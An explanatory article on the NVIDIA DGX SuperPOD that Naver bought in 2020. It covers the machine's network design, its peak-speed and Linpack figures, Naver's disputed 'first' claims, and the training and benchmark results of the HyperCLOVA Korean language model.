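# Naver's NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD, the supercomputer that trained HyperCLOVA

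## What did Naver buy in 2020, and why?

In October 2020 the South Korean internet company Naver began operating a supercomputer made of 140 DGX A100 servers from the American chip company NVIDIA. Naver used it to train HyperCLOVA, a large language model for Korean that it announced in May 2021. The DGX SuperPOD is NVIDIA's standard design for joining such servers, with network, storage and software, into a single machine.

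Naver (styled NAVER) runs Korea's leading search engine, as well as blogs, online communities, a shopping platform and a question-and-answer site. CLOVA is both its AI division and the brand name for its AI products. Naver Cloud, a separate group company, sells cloud computing and IT services and runs the group's data centres. It dates from 2009, according to its *Corporate Profile* (2023). CLOVA's researchers built HyperCLOVA, and their paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges Naver Cloud's technical support for the training environment.

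### Why one model needs a thousand chips

A language model like HyperCLOVA predicts the next token in a text, which may be a whole word or part of one, from the tokens before it. Researchers measure training text in tokens, and HyperCLOVA's makers collected about 560 billion. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them slightly, again and again, to improve the predictions. The largest version that Kim and colleagues describe has 82 billion parameters (82B).

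Every round of changes takes a great deal of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and much of it can be done at the same time. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made for computer graphics and became the usual chips for training AI. Each DGX A100 server, or node, in the cluster holds eight of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, so Naver's 140 nodes contained 1,120 GPUs. Naver and NVIDIA put the machine's peak speed at 700 petaflops, where one petaflop is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format used in the calculations.

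A single GPU had too little memory and was too slow to train the 82-billion-parameter model. A DGX A100 in 2020 had 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia, University of Florida building AI supercomputer*, which is 40 gigabytes per GPU. At two bytes each, 82 billion parameters take up 164 gigabytes, more than four GPUs can hold. Training needs far more memory because the software also stores, for every parameter, the direction of the next change and a running record of earlier ones. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to about 1.3 terabytes for the 82B model, more than four DGX A100 servers can hold.

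Kim and colleagues report that 1,024 A100 GPUs took 13.4 days to train the 82B model on 150 billion tokens. At the same pace, a single A100 would have taken between 37 and 38 years, if the model had fit on it. Engineers therefore divide both the model and the text among the GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange results at every step before the next can begin, so a slow connection anywhere can leave all of them idle. This is why buyers of such machines pay for a fast network as well as chips.

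### The order

The DGX A100 was a new product when Naver bought it. NVIDIA launched the server on 14 May 2020 (NVIDIA, 2020), and DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that it revealed a SuperPOD design with 140 of them at the same time. In July, the University of Florida became a public customer for a 140-server machine.

Naver's order came to light on 5 October, when NVIDIA (2020) announced that it would sell the SuperPOD ready-made. Until then a customer could follow the design as a blueprint. Now it could order the whole machine in blocks of 20 servers, from 20 up to 140, and NVIDIA's certified partners would rack, cable and configure it. NVIDIA promised installation in a few weeks in many cases, against the years that a traditional supercomputer can take to plan and deploy. The announcement named three customers:

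- Naver, with 140 servers, for research on language models and conversational AI
- Linköping University in Sweden, with 60, for academic and industrial research
- C-DAC, a computing centre under India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with 42, for work in fields from healthcare to agriculture

Naver was the only commercial company of the three, and it bought the largest configuration on offer, as Data Center Dynamics noted at the time. On the same day, NVIDIA announced Cambridge-1, its own 80-server SuperPOD in England.

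Naver announced its plans on 8 October. Jin-gyu Lee, in *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness*, reported that the company was building a machine of more than 700 petaflops and planned to use text from its search and messaging services to develop very large models of Korean and Japanese. Naver intended these to surpass GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had presented a few months earlier, and to be the first of their kind in any language other than English. GPT-3 had already drawn attention in Korea, where a September column in The Asia Business Daily, *How Will GPT-3 Change the Future of Korean Language?*, said that it wrote news articles and poetry with ease and had "astonished the world". It is unclear whether GPT-3 prompted the purchase, because neither October announcement gives the date of the order, and Naver may have placed it before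 GPT-3 appeared.

The two announcements differ slightly on how far the work had progressed. NVIDIA wrote on 5 October that CLOVA "is using" its SuperPOD, but expected installation in Korea by the end of the year. Three days later, Naver said it was still building the system. Naver has since said that the machine began operating in October 2020, but did not specify the day. The simplest reading is that it came into service late that month, or in stages.

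No reliable figure for what Naver paid has come to light, and neither total below is an estimate of it. Data Center Dynamics gave the cost of one DGX A100 as $199,000, so 140 servers would cost about $28 million before any discount. That is a rough floor for the hardware, and it excludes the network between the servers, shared storage, installation and electricity. The University of Florida's project, with the same number of servers, cost $70 million according to insideHPC (2020), but that sum also covered a data centre.

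### "AI sovereignty"

Naver has most often given AI sovereignty as its reason for buying the machine. In September 2021, Kang wrote in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty* that the company had introduced its supercomputer under that slogan. But Naver may have adopted the slogan after ordering the machine. Lee's report of October 2020 gives the aim as technological competitiveness and does not mention sovereignty. Sovereignty is prominent in the release announcing HyperCLOVA the following May (NAVER, 2021).

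Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver's AI Lab, made the case most fully in a June 2021 interview, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ambition for an 'AI Three Kingdoms' with the US and China*. Ha argued that if a company does not research an essential technology itself, its services come to depend on the global companies that do. Because those companies' AI does not match the images, language and data particular to Korea, Ha said, "the consequence of technological dependency is a decline in service quality." Worse services then leave the company further behind in global competition, which Ha called a vicious cycle. Ha expected a three-way contest between North America, China and Naver within five to ten years, with Naver leading the rest of the world. In the May release, CLOVA's chief executive, Seok-Keun Jeong, also cited both motives, "technological independence from other global tech companies"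 and an advantage in the race for AI leadership.

According to Kim and colleagues, English made up 92.7% of GPT-3's training text, and Korean less than 0.02% by character count. Naver Cloud later added a cost argument in *HyperCLOVA X*, an article on the European Commission's Futurium platform. Providers charge by the token, and a model designed around English may treat a common English word as one token but split a Korean word into several. Naver Cloud cites an experiment with OpenAI's later GPT-4 in which processing Korean cost 347% more than processing English. It also gives an example of what a model without Korean history in it will produce, ChatGPT's invented account of King Sejong, the fifteenth-century monarch, throwing a MacBook. It defines sovereign AI more strictly than Ha did, as infrastructure and models that let a country or company fully own and control its data under its own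 policy.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that foreign models are bad at Korean. GPT-3's training data was indeed weak in Korean, but any developer can fix that with more Korean text and a better set of tokens, so this justifies a Korean company building its own model only as long as foreign developers do not do so. The second is that whoever rents a model has no control over its price, content or continued supply, however good its Korean is. This claim assumes that Naver can afford to keep up, and in 2020 the company spent about 1.33 trillion won on all its research and development. It also treats Naver's independence as Korea's. A Korean shop or ministry that rents HyperCLOVA still depends on a supplier, though a domestic one, and Naver had an obvious commercial interest in being that supplier.

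The machine was American technology. NVIDIA designed the GPUs and the servers and sold the network that linked them. Kim and colleagues based their model on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's code for training very large models, and used GPT-3's architecture. So buying the machine gave Naver control only over the training data, the finished parameters and the daily running of the system. That control is valuable because a foreign company can withdraw a rented model overnight, whereas a supercomputer in Korea keeps working. Its owner depends on the maker mainly for spare parts and the next machine. Naver has since come to depend on NVIDIA for the model as well. NAVER Cloud (2026) describes HyperCLOVA X, the successor family, as advancing on the foundation of Nemotron, NVIDIA's line of open models.

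### First in Korea, or first in the world?

Naver has given more than one account of when it got its first SuperPOD and how many others had one before it. In a March 2022 release, Naver said it began operating the system in October 2020 and called itself the first private company in Korea with such infrastructure. A second release that week, summarizing Naver's talks at an NVIDIA conference, gives the same start date. In November 2023, Naver wrote that it had been operating supercomputers "since the latter half of 2020".

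Two years later, in October 2025, NAVER made a larger claim with a different date, announcing that in 2019 it had become the first company in the world to "commercialize" the SuperPOD. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud to Launch Subscription-Based GPU Business Powered by AI Infrastructure* quotes Naver Cloud's chief information officer, Lee Sang-jun, saying the same. DigitalToday also reported the claim in January 2026, when Naver completed a newer cluster. In June 2026 NAVER Cloud kept "first in the world" but changed the year back to 2020.

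The 140-server machine cannot date from 2019, because NVIDIA did not launch the DGX A100 until May 2020. Naver could in principle have bought an earlier SuperPOD in 2019. That year NVIDIA described one of its own, built from 96 older DGX-2H servers, and advertised the design as something "every enterprise" could now acquire. But no document from the time records one at Naver, and the company's 2023 statement rules it out, unless Naver did not count that machine as a supercomputer. Naver's October 2020 announcement also described the machine under construction as the first supercomputer at any Korean company, which would be strange if Naver already had one running. The 2019 date is most likely an error that later releases copied.

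The claim "first in the world, in 2020" is harder to dismiss. NVIDIA was certainly earlier, because its own 280-server SuperPOD, Selene, had already appeared in that year's published rankings by October 2020, so the claim can only be about customers. The University of Florida's order became public three months before Naver's, but its machine was not due to run until early 2021. Linköping and C-DAC were still building theirs when NVIDIA named them. The German car-parts maker Continental (2020) is a possible counterexample, since it had been running a cluster of more than 50 DGX systems in Frankfurt since the beginning of 2020. Continental and NVIDIA called it a DGX POD, but NVIDIA had built its 2019 SuperPOD on the DGX POD design, so the two differ partly in size and partly in product name.

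Naver may well have been the first customer anywhere to switch on a machine sold as a DGX SuperPOD, but nothing from 2020 establishes this. NVIDIA's October announcement listed Naver among the first buyers of the ready-made version without ranking them, and Naver at the time claimed only to be first among Korean companies. DigitalToday reported that when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Naver's headquarters on 8 June 2026, Naver's chairman, Lee Hae-jin, said Naver had been the first company in the world to build a SuperPOD. Huang called Naver a partner that had built one in Asia at an early stage.

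## How was the machine built, and was it Korea's fastest?

Naver published little about the inside of its 2020 SuperPOD, so the best guide to its layout is NVIDIA's reference design for a 140-server machine. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* (Tierney, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) first set out that design in May 2020, and NVIDIA had revised it fourteen times by October 2021. *DGX A100 SuperPOD*, a 2020 conference talk by Houston, NVIDIA's chief architect for AI systems, described the layout as it was nearer the time of Naver's order.

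### Inside one server

Each DGX A100 has eight GPUs and two ordinary 64-core AMD processors, which run the operating system and supply the GPUs with data. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between GPUs, carries up to 600 gigabytes per second in and out of each GPU. Six switch chips join the NVLink connections, so any GPU in the server can reach any other at full speed. This lets the eight GPUs work almost like one large GPU on a piece of a model too big for a single chip.

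Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, a fast, low-delay network common in supercomputers. Each DGX A100 has eight InfiniBand adapters for this traffic, one per GPU, and each adapter carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second in each direction. NVLink's 600 gigabytes per second is the total for both directions, so a GPU exchanges data about 12 times as fast with GPUs in the same server as with a GPU in another server. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a server. Each GPU still had four times as much network capacity as in NVIDIA's 2019 SuperPOD, where every 16 GPUs shared eight links of half the speed.

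Each server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, according to Houston, so 140 of them would draw up to 910 kilowatts, not counting switches, storage and cooling.

### The network between servers

NVIDIA arranged the network around the way GPUs exchange results during training. If a model fits in one server, engineers can cut it into eight slices, one per GPU, and give every server its own copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each step, the third GPU in every server has calculated changes to the same slice. The third GPUs have to average their results with each other, but they don't need results from the fourth GPUs. A model the size of HyperCLOVA spreads over several servers, which complicates the division, but much of the traffic still runs between GPUs that hold the same slice. NVIDIA explained in 2019 that its communication library, the software that manages these exchanges,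 sends data between servers only between GPUs in the same position.

The wiring of the SuperPOD follows this pattern. Each of the eight positions has its own network, called a plane. The design groups the servers into seven units of 20, and three levels of switches connect them:

- 56 leaf switches, eight in each unit. The first adapter of all 20 servers plugs into the unit's first leaf switch, the second adapter into its second, and so on.
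- 80 spine switches, ten for each plane. They join the plane's seven leaf switches, one from each unit.
- 28 core switches, in two groups of 14, which join the planes to one another.

These add up to 164 switches, although the parts list in the same document has 166. Each leaf switch has 20 cables down to the servers and 20 up to the spine. About 1,120 cables run between each level and the next, as many as there are GPUs, so in principle every GPU can send data at full speed at the same time. Engineers call this arrangement a full fat tree.

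Two GPUs that are each third in their servers exchange data through a single leaf switch if the servers are in the same unit. If the servers are in different units, the data passes through a leaf, a spine and another leaf. Data has to go up to the core only when it crosses from one plane to another, and software can often avoid this by first moving the data over NVLink to a GPU in the same server that is on the destination's plane. Shorter routes reduce delay and the chance of two streams meeting at one switch.

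If each of the eight GPUs in a server has one gigabyte to send, eight separate links working in parallel need at least 40 milliseconds, while one shared link of the same speed would need at least 320. A training run repeats such exchanges many thousands of times.

Houston described the design as optimized for SHARP, a feature that lets InfiniBand switches add up results as they pass through, so the GPUs send and receive less data. NVIDIA tested SHARP on 128 servers of Selene, its own SuperPOD, and found that it sped up data exchanges by an amount that depended on message size.

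### Storage and installation

Training text reaches the servers over a separate InfiniBand network, so reading files does not slow the exchanges between GPUs. Each server has two links to this network. To save money, NVIDIA gave the next level of links less capacity, so the servers' links can together carry about a quarter more data than that level can.

Training language models puts little load on this network. Tierney and colleagues recommend that a 140-server machine have storage that can deliver 50 gigabytes per second in total for language models, and 450 for work with large uncompressed images. Most text collections fit in the servers' own memory or drives. HyperCLOVA's 560 billion tokens would take up about 2.2 terabytes at four bytes each. Houston lists 15 terabytes of internal drive space per server, so every server could have kept a full copy.

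Saving the model is more demanding, because engineers store its state at intervals in case a fault stops the run. One save of the 82B model and its training records is about 1.3 terabytes, which takes a little over a minute to write at the design's recommended speed of 20 gigabytes per second.

The machine also has two slower Ethernet networks. Administrators use one for everyday management and the other to reach the servers even when their main software has failed.

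NVIDIA also planned for quick assembly. Houston reported that two engineers could install 20 servers in a shift, that a server was ready for users on average four hours after going into its rack, and that a 140-server SuperPOD took less than ten days. At that pace, Naver's machine, still under construction on 8 October 2020, could well have been running before the end of the month if the hardware had already arrived.

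### How much of this applies to Naver?

Public documents confirm that Naver had 140 DGX A100s, and Kim and colleagues report training HyperCLOVA on 128 of them. The other 12 may have been spares or used for other work. Each server's contents are also fairly certain, because the DGX A100 was a standard product. NVIDIA's October 2020 release confirms that the SuperPODs the company was shipping, including Naver's, used this type of InfiniBand.

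The number of switches, the division into planes and the storage recommendations come only from the design. Naver probably followed it closely, since it bought the ready-made version at exactly the size the design describes. The University of Florida, a comparable customer, did so. Its *Supercharging AI Research* lists 140 DGX A100s, ten InfiniBand connections per server and more than 200 switches of all kinds, consistent with the total of 206 in NVIDIA's parts list. But a buyer could choose a different storage system and fit the racks to its building, and no comparable details of Naver's choices are public.

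Naver also has not said whether its GPUs had 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, but 40 is much more likely. The DGX A100 had 40 gigabytes per GPU when it came out, and NVIDIA did not announce the 80-gigabyte A100 until November 2020, after Naver's machine had, by Naver's account, started running. The October 2021 version of the reference design lists 80 gigabytes, as does the University of Florida, but both are later. With 40 gigabytes each, Naver's 1,120 GPUs would have had 44.8 terabytes in total, half the 89.6 in the later design. The amount of memory affects how many GPUs a model has to be spread over, but not the machine's peak speed.

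### What does "700 petaflops" mean?

A GPU's speed depends on how precisely it calculates. Numbers stored in 64 bits are accurate to about 16 decimal digits, which scientists need for tasks such as weather simulation. Language models can be trained with much less precise numbers, and engineers do most of the calculations in 16 bits, with two or three accurate digits. TF32, a format that NVIDIA introduced with the A100, lies in between. It covers the same range of sizes as an ordinary 32-bit number but keeps fewer digits. The A100's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, work fastest on the shortest formats.

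The table multiplies NVIDIA's peak speeds for one A100 by the 1,120 GPUs in Naver's machine. A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop.

| Number format | One A100 (teraflops) | Calculation | 1,120 GPUs (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, sparse | 624 | 624 × 1,120 ÷ 1,000 | 699 |
| 16-bit, dense | 312 | 312 × 1,120 ÷ 1,000 | 349 |
| TF32, dense | 156 | 156 × 1,120 ÷ 1,000 | 175 |
| 64-bit, tensor cores | 19.5 | 19.5 × 1,120 ÷ 1,000 | 22 |

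Naver's figure of 700 petaflops is for 16-bit calculations on sparse tables of numbers, in which many entries are zero. The A100 can skip zeros only if every group of four values contains at least two of them. It then finishes the same multiplication in half the time, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Ordinary language model training does not meet this condition, because almost none of the parameters are exactly zero. Developers can meet it by setting half of a model's parameters to zero, but they usually do this after training, so that the finished model takes less computation to run.

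The upper limit for training HyperCLOVA is therefore the dense figure of 349 petaflops, and a real training run stays well below it. Tierney and colleagues use both sparse and dense figures in one document. They call the DGX A100 a 5-petaflop system, which is its sparse speed, and 140 of them would give Naver's figure of 700 petaflops. But they rate the complete 140-server machine at 336 petaflops, or 300 teraflops per GPU, so they seem to have rounded down the dense speed of 312 teraflops.

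The figure of 312 teraflops can mislead because it is both the A100's dense 16-bit speed and its sparse TF32 speed, which is twice the dense TF32 speed of 156. A presentation by Samsung SDS (2020), the Samsung group's IT services company, gives 312 as the speed for 32-bit training, which matches the sparse TF32 figure.

The figure of 140 in descriptions of Naver's machine is the number of servers, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because NVIDIA rated its own 2019 SuperPOD, which had 1,536 of the older V100 GPUs, at 144 petaflops. Naver's machine did not have a peak of 140 petaflops on any of the usual measures. A score of 140 petaflops on the 64-bit test that ranks the world's supercomputers would have been extraordinary for Korea in 2020. Even in June 2026, the country's top machine, built with 4,080 much newer GPUs, scored 137.4 petaflops, according to Herald Business' *Two of Korea's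 top 5 supercomputers operated by single firm*.

### Was it Korea's fastest?

Nobody is known to have called Naver's machine Korea's fastest AI supercomputer in 2020 or 2021. Naver made a narrower claim at the time, that it was the first Korean company with a supercomputer. Kang repeated that claim in September 2021 and quoted an unnamed person in the industry, who called the machine "top-tier if limited to AI research" and thought it could place high in the TOP500. Naver did claim to have Korea's fastest AI supercomputer in November 2023, but it was referring to Sejong, a later machine with twice as many GPUs.

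The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, and the machine's speed is the number of operations divided by the time. According to TOP500, a machine at the Korea Meteorological Administration solved about 7.6 million equations at 16.75 petaflops in 2021, which must have taken about five hours.

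Owners decide whether to run the Linpack test and submit a score. TOP500's page for Naver lists only Sejong, which entered in November 2023, so the 2020 SuperPOD has no official score. But other machines built from the same servers have scores, and Linpack speed grows roughly in proportion to the number of servers.

The University of Florida's machine is the closest match to Naver's, with the same number of servers, 140. It scored 17.2 petaflops and ranked 22nd in the world in June 2021, according to TOP500 (2021). NAVER reported 32.97 petaflops for Sejong's 2,240 GPUs, the equivalent of 280 servers. Cambridge-1, NVIDIA's machine in England, was expected to reach 8 petaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics, but CIO Influence reported that it reached 9.68 when NVIDIA tested it. The CIO Influence article also gives 5.25 petaflops for BerzeLiUs, Linköping University's machine. Houston reported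 27.6 petaflops for Selene in 2020.

| Machine | Servers | Linpack score (petaflops) | Scaled to 140 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Florida, 2021 | 140 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Cambridge-1, 2021 | 80 | 9.68 | 16.9 |
| Sejong, 2023 | 280 | 32.97 | 16.5 |
| Cambridge-1, as planned in 2020 | 80 | 8 | 14.0 |
| Selene, 2020 | 280 | 27.6 | 13.8 |
| BerzeLiUs, 2021 | 60 | 5.25 | 12.3 |

The spread comes partly from engineers learning to tune the test for the A100, and partly from differences in GPU memory. GPUs with more memory can hold a larger set of equations and spend more of the test at full speed. The University of Florida had the 80-gigabyte version. Naver could probably have reached 16 or 17 petaflops with a well-tuned test in 2021, but about 14 is a safer guess for October 2020, when its GPUs probably had 40 gigabytes each.

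To be Korea's fastest, Naver's machine had to beat Nurion, which the state-run Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information had operated since 2018. TOP500's *Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information* gives Nurion's score as 13.93 petaflops, which put it 21st in the world in November 2020. Naver's machine might have been slightly faster or slightly slower than Nurion, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

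Any lead Naver's machine had on Linpack was also brief. The weather agency's machine entered the TOP500 list in June 2021 at 16.75 petaflops, about level with the better estimates for Naver's. The agency had two such machines, Guru and Maru, and TOP500 later recorded 18.0 petaflops for each, more than any of the estimates. In November 2021 Samsung's SSC-21 entered in 11th place, as The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Latest Supercomputer Already Drops in Ranking* reported. TOP500 listed its score as 25.18 petaflops, well beyond what 140 DGX A100s could reach.

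Naver's machine had a much clearer advantage over the public supercomputers for AI work. Nurion and the weather agency's machines use Intel processors and have no GPUs. Their 64-bit peaks are about 25 petaflops each. These processors run roughly twice as fast on 32-bit numbers but no faster than that on 16-bit ones, so each machine could reach at most about 51 petaflops when training a language model, compared with 349 for Naver's. By this measure, the 2020 SuperPOD was very likely the fastest publicly known machine in Korea, although a company with a larger private cluster would not have had to announce it.

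SSC-21 also ended that lead, because Samsung built it with A100s. TOP500 does not give the number of GPUs, but it counts each A100 as 108 cores, and SSC-21's total of 204,160 cores is consistent with 1,760 GPUs and two 32-core processors for every eight GPUs. The GPUs' dense 16-bit peak would be about 549 petaflops, more than 1.5 times Naver's. Naver's lead in AI speed lasted at most about 13 months, from October 2020 until SSC-21 appeared on the list in November 2021, and was shorter if Samsung had the machine running earlier.

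## How was HyperCLOVA trained on it?

Kim and colleagues, whose September 2021 paper is the most detailed public account of the training, used 128 of the machine's 140 servers, or 1,024 GPUs (91% of the total). They trained eight versions of HyperCLOVA, ranging from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. Naver had started work on the model in September 2020, a month before the machine began running, according to *네이버 AI플랫폼 CLOVA 그리고 초대규모 AI HyperCLOVA* (하, 박 and colleagues, 2021), a Korean-language article whose first author is Ha Jung-woo.

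### The training text

Kim and colleagues collected text from Naver's services and outside sources, which came to 561.8 billion tokens after cleaning. Nearly half came from blogs, including those on Naver's blog service.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Online communities | 83.3 | 15% |
| News | 73.8 | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| Naver's question-and-answer site | 27.3 | 5% |
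| Everything else | 62.7 | 11% |

About 97% of the text was Korean, 2% English and 0.5% Japanese. Korean Wikipedia supplied only 0.04%, so HyperCLOVA learned its Korean largely from informal writing, and the team had to filter heavily. The team trained a small classifier to tell encyclopedia articles from ordinary web pages, and used it to discard low-quality documents. They also removed duplicates, spam and documents with too much swearing. Reviews were often repetitive, because some sites set rules on their length. From the question-and-answer site, the team kept only answers accepted by the questioner or written by certified experts, such as doctors and lawyers. They masked phone numbers, bank accounts and resident registration numbers, but kept the age and gender encoded in the registration numbers.

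The team trained each model in the paper on a random sample of the collection. The models it compared with one another had each been trained on 150 billion tokens, about 27% of the total. It later continued training the 39B and 82B models to 300 billion tokens. NAVER wrote in March 2022 that it had trained HyperCLOVA on more than 560 billion tokens, but for these models at least, that figure is the size of the whole collection.

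### How Megatron-LM divides a model

Naver built on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA code introduced in a 2019 paper by Shoeybi and colleagues. HyperCLOVA, like GPT-3, is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the text one after another. The 82B model has 64 layers, which represent each token as a row of 10,240 numbers. Most of the computation consists of multiplying these rows by large tables of parameters.

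Megatron-LM cuts up the tables within each layer. In GPT-3's design, the largest part of a layer multiplies each row by a table four times as wide, here 40,960 columns, and then by a second table that brings the result back to 10,240 numbers. If eight GPUs share this work, it goes as follows:

1. Each GPU holds 5,120 columns of the first table and calculates 5,120 of the intermediate numbers. It can do this alone, because every column produces its own number.
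2. Each GPU also holds the 5,120 rows of the second table that apply to the numbers it has just calculated. Multiplying by them gives a full row of 10,240 numbers, but each is only part of the correct total.
3. The GPUs add their eight partial rows together, and all of them receive the finished row.

The rest of the layer is attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention is divided into separate units called heads. The 82B model has 80 of them, so each of the eight GPUs could take ten. The GPUs then add up their results again. They do this twice per layer as the model makes its predictions, and twice more as the software works out how to change the parameters. Because the GPUs exchange results so often, engineers usually keep this kind of split inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

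The 82B model was too big to train on one server's eight GPUs, so this split alone was not enough. NVIDIA later added a way to put successive groups of layers on different servers, with each server passing its results to the next. Engineers can also train several copies of the model on different text and average the resulting changes to the model. Kim and colleagues do not say how they combined these methods, or how many GPUs held each copy of the model.

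### What the 82B run adds up to

The 82B model took 13.4 days to learn from 150 billion tokens. A standard approximation turns this into a speed. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the changes takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. The calculation for Naver's run is:

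- 6 × 82 billion parameters × 150 billion tokens = 7.4 × 10^22 operations
- 13.4 days = 1.16 million seconds
- 7.4 × 10^22 operations ÷ 1.16 million seconds = about 64 petaflops
- 64 petaflops ÷ 1,024 GPUs = about 62 teraflops per GPU

The A100's dense 16-bit peak is 312 teraflops, so utilisation, the share of that peak used for useful calculation, was about 20%. The training speed was only 9% of Naver's figure of 700 petaflops, but more than half of that gap comes from how Naver calculated its figure.

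| | Petaflops |
|---|---|
| Naver's figure: all 1,120 GPUs, sparse | 700 |
| All 1,120 GPUs, dense | 349 |
| The 1,024 GPUs in the run, dense | 319 |
| Useful calculation in the run | 64 |

Only the last drop, from 319 to 64 petaflops, reflects how the training went. Kim and colleagues do not break it down, but such losses have familiar causes. GPUs sit idle while they wait for one another's results. If the layers are on different servers, the last servers sit idle at the start of each step, and the first sit idle in the middle, while the later layers are being processed. Many small operations also spend more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating. If the 13.4 days include pauses for saving the model or restarting after a fault, the machine ran faster than 64 petaflops while it was training.

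The formula omits the GPUs' direct comparisons between tokens in attention, which would add about 3% to the arithmetic if HyperCLOVA read text in stretches of 2,048 tokens, as GPT-3 did. It also omits recalculation. Engineers often save memory by having GPUs discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic without training the model any further. If Naver did this, each GPU performed about 83 teraflops, or 27% of its peak.

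Even so, 20% was low for this hardware. In April 2021 NVIDIA's Megatron-LM team reported 140 teraflops per GPU for a 76-billion-parameter model on 1,024 A100s, counting repeated calculations. Excluding those, the rate was about 105 teraflops, or 34% of peak. At that rate Naver's run would have taken about eight days. But NVIDIA's engineers were tuning their own code on their own machine, and Naver may have started before their latest improvements were available. Naver later noted that Jensen Huang had named it as an early adopter of NVIDIA's framework for training language models.

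Each training step used a batch of 1,024 pieces of text. If each piece was 2,048 tokens long, a step would have covered about 2.1 million tokens and taken about 16 seconds. The whole run would then have needed about 71,500 steps.

Training the 300-billion-token version of the 82B model would have taken about 27 days at the same speed. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, required about 3.15 × 10^23 operations by the same formula, which would have taken Naver about 57 days. NVIDIA's team estimated that training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s would take 34 days. These estimates suggest that Naver could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in one to two months if it used the machine for nothing else.

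Kim and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and more training text increase energy consumption. They suggest more efficient hardware, such as FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), but give no energy measurements of their own. At NVIDIA's maximum of 6.5 kilowatts per server, 128 servers running for 13.4 days would use at most about 268 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, storage and network switches.

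### What the runs showed

The team tested the models by few-shot prompting, putting between four and 70 worked examples into the prompt, depending on the task, and leaving the parameters unchanged. The last column below gives the score of a smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task. All scores run from 0 to 100. For reading, F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and for translation, BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation.

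| Task | 137M | 1.3B | 13B | 82B | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, KorQuAD (F1) | 23.9 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (accuracy) | 73.1 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Topics of news headlines (F1) | 29.0 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Sentences with similar meaning (F1) | 59.5 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 2.8 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
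| Korean to English (BLEU) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 40.3 |

Kim and colleagues write that scores rise "monotonically" with model size, meaning without any dips, but their results contain a few. Accuracy on film reviews slips slightly between 1.3B and 6.9B, as does English-to-Korean translation between 6.9B and 13B. Scores for sentence similarity fall to 52.2 at 760M, recover to 60.9 at 1.3B and then barely change up to 39B. The overall trend is still clearly upward, but going from 13B to 82B took 6.3 times the computation and added only 2.7 points on KorQuAD. At the 82B run's speed, training the 13B model would have taken only about two days.

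The largest model came close to the specialized ones on reading questions and film reviews, with no training on either task. Its translation into English was very weak, which Kim and colleagues tentatively attribute to the small amount of English in the training text. Naver later trained HyperCLOVA X, which the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) calls an updated version of HyperCLOVA, on text that was only about a third Korean.

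The team got better results from p-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to place alongside the input. With it, the 39B model classified 93.0% of film reviews correctly, compared with 91.1% for the best specialized model tested. The 13B model reached 90.7% with 4,000 training examples, while the specialized model used 150,000.

Kim and colleagues also tested how best to split Korean text into tokens. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so a written word often contains several units of meaning. GPT-3's method works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and a Korean character takes three of them. Naver's tokenizer first separates the units of meaning with a language analysis program, then applies the byte method to the pieces. The team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with this tokenizer, the plain byte method,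 and a method based on whole characters.

| Task | Naver's method | Bytes | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| KorQuAD (F1) | 73.0 | 70.3 | 66.1 |
| News topics (F1) | 58.7 | 48.3 | 23.9 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The difference is greatest for headlines, where one unreadable word can hide the topic. The character method had no token for one syllable of the Korean word for "project", so the model could not interpret headlines containing it. Naver's method did worse than the plain byte method only when translating into English. The team used a small model because three 82B runs of 150 billion tokens would have occupied the machine for 40 days, so the size of the advantage at 82B is unknown.

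These results are all from 2021 and come from models trained only to continue text, so they don't show what Korean language models can do now.

### The 204B model

On 25 May 2021 NAVER announced that HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, more than GPT-3's 175 billion, and called it the biggest Korean language model in the world. Kim and colleagues, writing four months later, cover only smaller models and do not mention this one. 하 and colleagues mention it but give its size as 205 billion, probably through rounding.

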